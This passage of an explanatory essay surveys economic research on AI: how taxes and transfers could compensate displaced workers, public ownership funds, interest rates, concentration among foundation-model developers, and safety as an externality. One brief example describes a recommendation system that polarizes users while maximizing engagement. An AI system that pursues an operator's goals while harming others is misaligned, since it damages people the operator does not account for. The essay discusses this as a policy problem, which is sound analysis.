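The arithmetic is correct, but it combines the winners' gains with the losers' losses. In the extreme scenario, restoring cognitive workers' total wages to their level without AI would take about 9 percent of GDP a year, more than a third of the output that AI adds. Higher wages for electricians help unemployed accountants only if the government taxes and redistributes some of the gains.

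Tabarrok thinks even this overstates the problem. Over ten years, many accountants will retire and young people will choose other careers, although he admits that this would not help much by 2030. He would also cut payroll taxes, which raise about 6 percent of GDP, and tax consumption instead. With a labor share of 45 percent, he estimates that each dollar shifted would lower workers' taxes by 55 cents on net. That assumes capital owners account for 55 percent of consumption. They save more of their income than workers do, so the relief would probably be smaller at first. A payroll tax cut would not help people without a job, and Tabarrok accepts that they would still need payments. Dynan and colleagues add that the cut could weaken political support for Social Security and Medicare, which Americans regard as benefits they have earned.

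The total could also be smaller. The website The State of AI drew attention to a footnote in the paper behind the 2030 scenarios, which describes a case where AI is only as powerful as in the substantial scenario, but firms deploy it as in the extreme one and capital is scarce. Output then rises by just 7.2 percent, total labor income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gains. Tabarrok agrees that redistribution becomes very difficult if the labor share collapses without much growth. Finance ministries may therefore struggle most if AI can replace people without being good enough to make the country much richer.

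Dynan and colleagues estimated how several outcomes would affect US federal debt if Congress changed nothing. Their baseline comes from the Congressional Budget Office, which projects that debt will rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP over thirty years.

| Effect of AI over 30 years | GDP | Debt, in points of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows 0.5 points a year faster, all incomes rise | +16% | −39 |
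| Same growth, only the top fifth gains | +16% | −49 |
| Productivity grows 1 point a year faster, 6% fewer people work, only capital owners in the top fifth gain | +35% | −49 |
| Same, but the top fifth gains from both work and capital | +35% | −94 |

Debt is lower than in the baseline in every case, so AI need not cause a budget crisis. But the last two rows support Korinek and Lockwood's concern about the tax base. When all the extra income goes to capital, the government collects far less revenue from the same growth, because Dynan and colleagues put the effective tax rate on that income at 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the top fifth's income as a whole.

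They also warn that the improvement may be partly illusory. In the first row, about 30 of the 39 points come from public spending that fails to keep up with the economy. Retirees, for example, would fall further and further behind workers. Congress has not let most kinds of spending shrink this way in the past, and it would face even more pressure to spend if millions of people had lost their jobs.

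### Ownership instead of taxes

A sovereign wealth fund, a public fund that holds shares in companies, would give the government part of AI's profits without a new tax on investment. Korinek and Lockwood value it mainly as insurance, because it pays out if AI transforms the economy and labor taxes fail. The fund earns little if AI has less effect than expected, but labor taxes still work in that case. They see similar merits in windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share any exceptional future profits, and in "universal basic capital", which gives every citizen a stake in AI companies.

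Dynan and colleagues point out that taking away shares is harder than repealing a tax, and that companies have no reason to hide profits from their own shareholders. But someone has to pay for the shares, and a fund that borrows to buy them bets public money that they will return more than the interest on the debt. Much of the wealth from AI also builds up before companies sell shares to the public, so the fund might have to make risky early investments. Politicians might be tempted to use the fund to reward favored firms.

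Anthropic (2026) proposed a version of universal basic capital in its *Economic Policy Framework*, under which all Americans would have investment accounts. Shares in AI companies could help fund them. The company concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. It suggests supporting these people with automatic extensions of unemployment benefits and with wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job.

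### Steering technology

Governments could also try to prevent some of the losses. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue in *Steering Technological Progress* that when it makes sense to favor technologies that are good for workers depends on how much redistribution costs.

Suppose a robot would add 100 to output, with owners gaining 150 and workers losing 50. A tool that makes workers more productive would add only 90, with owners gaining 80 and workers 10. If transfers cost nothing, the robot is better: owners can give workers 60, which leaves workers 10 ahead and owners 90 ahead. But if a quarter of every dollar transferred is lost, owners have to give up 80 for workers to receive 60, which leaves owners only 70 ahead. The tool is then better for owners and just as good for workers.

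Steering technological progress is worth more where the safety net works badly. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the benefits of steering grow as technology devalues labor but shrink past a certain point, because raising wages by a tenth does little for people once wages are a small part of their income. Beyond that point, people have to be supported mainly through redistribution, and steering should aim at technologies that directly improve their lives.

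Korinek and Lockwood would generally leave robots untaxed before labor has lost most of its value. But they acknowledge in their technical paper that a robot tax, though a poor way to raise money, could push firms towards inventions that complement workers, and the case for it is strongest in that same period. A government would still have to guess which inventions will help workers, and it may not be clear early on whether an AI tool will end up assisting people or replacing them.

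### Interest rates and demand

Central banks try to estimate the neutral interest rate, which neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. In his keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek described two opposing effects of AI on this rate. Companies compete for funds to build data centers, which pushes it up, while workers who fear for their jobs save more, which pushes it down. The net effect depends partly on what households could live on if they lost their jobs.

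Korinek expects the neutral rate after AGI to equal the return on machines minus their depreciation. With the numbers he and Suh used for their AGI scenarios, that would be 40 percent a year, which is too high to treat as a forecast. Even much smaller increases would matter to a government with large debts. Dynan and colleagues assume that interest rates rise roughly in line with productivity growth. Without that increase, debt in their mildest case would be another 12 percentage points of GDP lower after thirty years.

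Korinek suggests that central banks watch how intensively firms use machines and computing capacity, since unemployment would be a less useful guide to inflation. Inflation could become harder to interpret long before AGI. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, argues that AI can affect inflation by changing how firms set prices and pass on costs, even when the usual measures of spare capacity stay the same.

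If AI puts many office workers out of a job, cutting interest rates is a poorly targeted response. It makes borrowing cheaper for everyone, including the companies building data centers, while the drop in spending comes from people who have lost their pay. Korinek therefore prefers fiscal policy, since a government can send money directly to those households and leave the central bank to manage the economy as a whole. A slow response could do harm, because job losses could reduce spending and so cause further job losses. Korinek and colleagues left this possibility out of their scenarios for 2030, so unemployment could rise higher than they project.

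## Market concentration, AI safety and international cooperation

Korinek and Lockwood count monopoly profits among the best things to tax, but in late 2024 the companies selling the most advanced AI models charged barely enough to cover the cost of running them. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) explains why a few companies could still dominate the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

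### Why a few companies could dominate

A company pays to train a model once, however many people use it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Using a model is much cheaper. In November 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens. A company with ten times as many customers as its rival has a tenth of the training cost per customer, so it can charge less and still make money. It can also spread the cost across industries, because the same model can edit a letter, check computer code and plan a holiday.

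Spending on compute for leading models has roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Suppose customers pay a total of $6 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each company has to spend $1 billion a year on training to keep up. Six companies can then break even. If training costs triple every year while the $6 billion only doubles, four companies can break even after one year and only one after three. If both triple, six still can. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear which will grow faster, so the market could concentrate but won't necessarily do so.

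New companies also struggle to get the chips, data and researchers they need. By one estimate, Nvidia supplied 98 percent of the graphics chips in data centers. Good public text is running out, and 79 percent of American news sites have blocked OpenAI from collecting theirs. Google and Meta can train on data from their own platforms. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to leave the leading companies.

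Korinek and Vipra fear that the market could "tip", as several markets for digital platforms did. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to be the survivor that could later charge monopoly prices. The market could therefore become a monopoly even if competition is fierce now.

The comparison with platforms is imperfect. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. User data does improve a model, though a smaller company can catch up if additional data soon stops helping much. But AI has a feedback loop that platforms lacked, since the company with the best model can use it to build the next one faster. If progress doesn't become much harder, the company's lead could keep growing.

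Big technology companies could also extend their power into AI through vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud computing supplier while developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra warn that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. Integration can also help customers, because a single company adds one profit margin where two companies would each add their own.

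### Competition in 2024 and the proposed remedies

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers would have preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked one only 58 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months. Revenue was less evenly spread. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together received 69 percent of spending on generative AI.

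The price cut alone is weak evidence of competition, since better chips and algorithms would lower a monopolist's costs too. It is also a poor guide to the cost of building the next leading model, and that cost is what would drive companies out of the market.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are better evidence. According to the rankings that Korinek and Vipra cite, users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Meta's free Llama 3.1 only about 60 percent of the time. A company that charged monopoly prices would have faced a free alternative that was almost as good, so the market had not tipped by then. But free alternatives depend on someone continuing to pay to train models and give them away. Meta could afford this because it earns its money from advertising. The rankings also leave out unreleased models, which matter most for the feedback loop that worries Korinek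 and Vipra.

Their remedies address the causes they identify. Governments could create public datasets or make companies share data, although this would conflict with privacy laws. Common technical standards would make it easier to switch between models. Companies might have to disclose research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools, to keep the leader from getting further ahead. Antitrust authorities would get more power to block takeovers before they happen and would also examine deals that are not formally mergers. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI in connection with a $650 million licensing deal.

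Korinek and Vipra suggest that if AI becomes as essential as electricity, its providers might have to serve all customers on equal terms, as utilities do. They would also hold AI to the same liability and professional rules as people. Nurses in some American hospitals risk a penalty if they override an algorithm that turns out to be right, which gives them a reason to follow it even when they believe it is wrong.

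Competition rules could take effect too slowly for the AI market. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a company has to meet the criteria for a dominant "gatekeeper" for three years before the strictest rules apply. The 16 labs that overtook the original GPT-4 did so in less than two years.

### From market power to political power

Korinek and Vipra write that if AI could do all work, the market for foundation models "would be the entire economy", and whoever controlled it would have unprecedented power. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft, warns that dominant companies could shape regulation to suit themselves and that an error or attack at a single provider could harm all of society.

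Intellectual property could increase this power. An idea costs almost nothing to share, but patents and copyright let its owner charge for it, which rewards people for coming up with ideas. Korinek gives the example of medicines that are cheap to make but too expensive for many patients. If AI cut the cost of finding a drug from $1 billion to $10 million, a patent of the same length would reward its owner far more than was needed to justify the search. He asks who should own what AI invents, what should count as original and how long protection should last, but proposes no new rules. Patents could be made shorter, but this would need exceptions where most of the cost comes from something AI does not make cheaper, such as testing drugs on patients.

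Copyright also affects who can build AI. Requiring AI companies to pay for training data would give writers and publishers a share of the gains, but it could leave fewer companies in the market, because established companies could afford the payments more easily than new ones.

In *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), Korinek and Stephanie Bell of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, describe a feedback loop between inequality and weak democracy. Inequality gives the rich more political influence and feeds corruption, populism and discontent. A weakened democracy then does less to reduce inequality. For example, if AI raised inequality by 10 percent and each round of political effects added half as much as the round before, the total increase would be 20 percent. If each round added as much as the one before, inequality would keep rising.

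The loop also works in reverse, so anything that strengthens democracy could reduce inequality. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) proposes, among other measures, public funding of election campaigns, limits on moving between government and industry, and letting citizens decide how to spend part of public budgets. Bell and Korinek also want stronger unions, especially for office workers. But unions get much of their power from the threat to strike, which loses its force in Korinek's model of an economy with AGI because machines can replace the strikers. Workers would therefore need to use their votes to secure a share of AI's gains before strikes stopped being effective.

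### Where safety fits in

Korinek discusses AI safety under several of his eight challenges rather than as a separate one. He treats it mainly under global governance, as a public good that benefits all of humanity while a few developers pay for it. Under antitrust, he says that regulators must deal with the risks of powerful AI. Under fiscal policy, he suggests public research spending to keep AGI in line with human values. In his conclusion, he invites economists to design incentives for companies to build safe systems. He thus divides responsibility for safety among several groups, but does not say how much to spend on it or who should pay.

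Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected harm worldwide, of which the company would bear $200 million. The precaution is worth taking for society as a whole, but a company that looks only at its own costs would skip it. The other $9.8 billion of expected harm is an externality, an effect on other people that the company doesn't pay for.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use this idea to distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned AI system pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others, while a socially aligned one pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account everyone it affects.

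In one of their examples, a developer wants to screen job applications without racial bias and removes race from the data. The system infers race from names, addresses and schools, and still makes biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the developer did not get what he wanted. In another example, a social network's recommendation system keeps users engaged, as its operator intended, but makes them more politically polarized. The operator finds out and changes nothing, so social alignment fails.

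Better engineering could fix the hiring system, but the social network needs outside pressure. Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments like those for new airports, bans on the worst uses, and taxes on activities that are harmful only in excess. They would apply some rules directly to AI systems as well as to their operators. Checking a lending algorithm for bias, for example, is easier than checking hundreds of loan officers.

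It is harder to say what society wants. Three people voting on three options can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method avoids all such problems unless one person decides everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that AI respect the choices on which people broadly agree, such as avoiding human extinction. They suggest that almost everyone would also oppose replacing all human labor without ensuring that people have enough to live on. By this definition, AI that does what its owners want is still misaligned if it makes them rich while everyone else loses their income. The definition offers much less guidance on questions that divide people, including most of the taxes and transfers that Korinek's agenda requires.

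Korinek and Balwit warn in *Aligned with Whom?* that social alignment may be an afterthought for an AI system's creators. A company that delays a model to make it safer loses revenue and part of its lead over rivals. It still has a commercial reason to wait if the model works badly for its customers, but that reason is much weaker if the model serves them well and harms other people.

### Competition or control

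Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may lead companies to neglect safety research, and that governments may have to accept less competition to protect humanity from greater harm. *Neural Network Effects*, a short version of their study from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, says that some centralized control may be necessary. Stanford economist Charles Jones, interviewed by Gilson (2026), compares the race between AI labs to a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab expects the others to continue regardless of what it does, and may think it is safer than they are, so it keeps racing even if everyone would be better off slowing down.

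A few companies could agree on precautions more easily than many, and regulators could watch them more closely. But this concentration would also create the political power that Korinek and Vipra fear, and the companies might use it to weaken the regulators. A monopoly in one country also wouldn't end the race with other countries. In November 2024, for example, several Chinese labs ranked close behind the American leaders.

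Competition and safety conflict most over two of Korinek and Vipra's remedies, open-source AI and compulsory sharing of research. Both make it easier for new companies to compete, but they also spread dangerous capabilities, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Equal treatment of customers, easier switching between providers and limits on exclusive contracts carry much less of this risk, so governments can do a good deal for competition before they have to choose between it and safety.

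### Putting a price on catastrophe

Korinek's models of growth and wages leave out the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* mocked this omission in the September 2026 scenarios. Shortly before their release, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

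Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks and political economy among the things they leave out, and say that these could be important in any of their scenarios. The omission is reasonable in a model of how AI affects jobs if no catastrophe occurs. It becomes a problem if governments use the results to decide how fast AI should advance, because the model includes the benefits of speed but not the greatest harm it could cause.

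Jones, a co-author of those scenarios, had already shown how economists could include that cost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much people should give up now to lower the risk that AI kills everyone. They should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as the extra safety it could buy. This gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

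where s is the share of income to spend on safety and δ is the remaining risk. η is the percentage by which the risk falls if spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of consumption. With a 1 percent risk and a cautious η of 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of their income.

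Jones's full model gives much larger amounts of spending. In the baseline, the risk of extinction is 1 percent after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| At most a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
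| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Future people count as much as everyone alive today | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The baseline result is much higher than 1.8 percent because it assumes that safety spending works better, with η at about 0.28 instead of 0.01. Nobody has measured η. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which makes it hard to know what large sums would achieve.

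Even so, the case for spending more than today does not require certainty of disaster or concern for future generations. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

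The model treats society as one person who both pays for safety and benefits from it, so it cannot show how to get rival companies and countries to pay. Jones suggests taxing graphics chips to fund safety research. Korinek and Lockwood object to taxing computing hardware for revenue, but their objection would not rule out this tax, since a tax on harm has a different purpose. The tax would be crude, though, because a chip that runs a harmless translation service would be taxed as much as one that trains a dangerous model.

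### Countries without AI companies

Korinek wants governments to agree on standards for AGI, check that others follow them and coordinate safety research. They have a selfish reason to try, because a catastrophe would harm their own citizens too. They have little such reason to share AI's economic gains with poorer countries.

Many poorer countries have grown by exporting goods that take a lot of labor to make. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI could reverse the gains these countries have made from trade over the past half century. Suppose an hour of sewing costs $15 in a rich country and $2 in a poor one. Clothing companies accept long shipping routes to save the $13. If a machine can do the same work for $1 anywhere, they can avoid the shipping by producing near their customers, and workers in the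 poor country can compete only by accepting less than $1.

Korinek and Stiglitz also expect AI to save natural resources, which would hurt countries that export them. In his 2024 paper, however, Korinek thinks raw materials could become more valuable as machines become plentiful. Mineral exporters might therefore do well while garment exporters suffer. Profits would still tend to go to the countries where the leading AI companies are based.

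Poorer countries could gain from cheap medical advice or tutoring, and open-weight models would let them use AI without depending on a foreign company's prices. They would still need chips and electricity to run the models, and exports to pay for these. A government could tax the AI services its citizens buy, but much of the tax would probably fall on those citizens rather than on the foreign owners.

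A government can tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country. Korinek points out that no established institution can do this between countries on a large scale. He calls for new institutions, and he and Stiglitz propose reforms to global economic governance, but rich countries would have to agree to pay. Even the more generous plans for sharing AI's profits usually exclude people in other countries. For example, the investment accounts that Anthropic has proposed would be for Americans, so a garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to an American company's AI would receive nothing from them.
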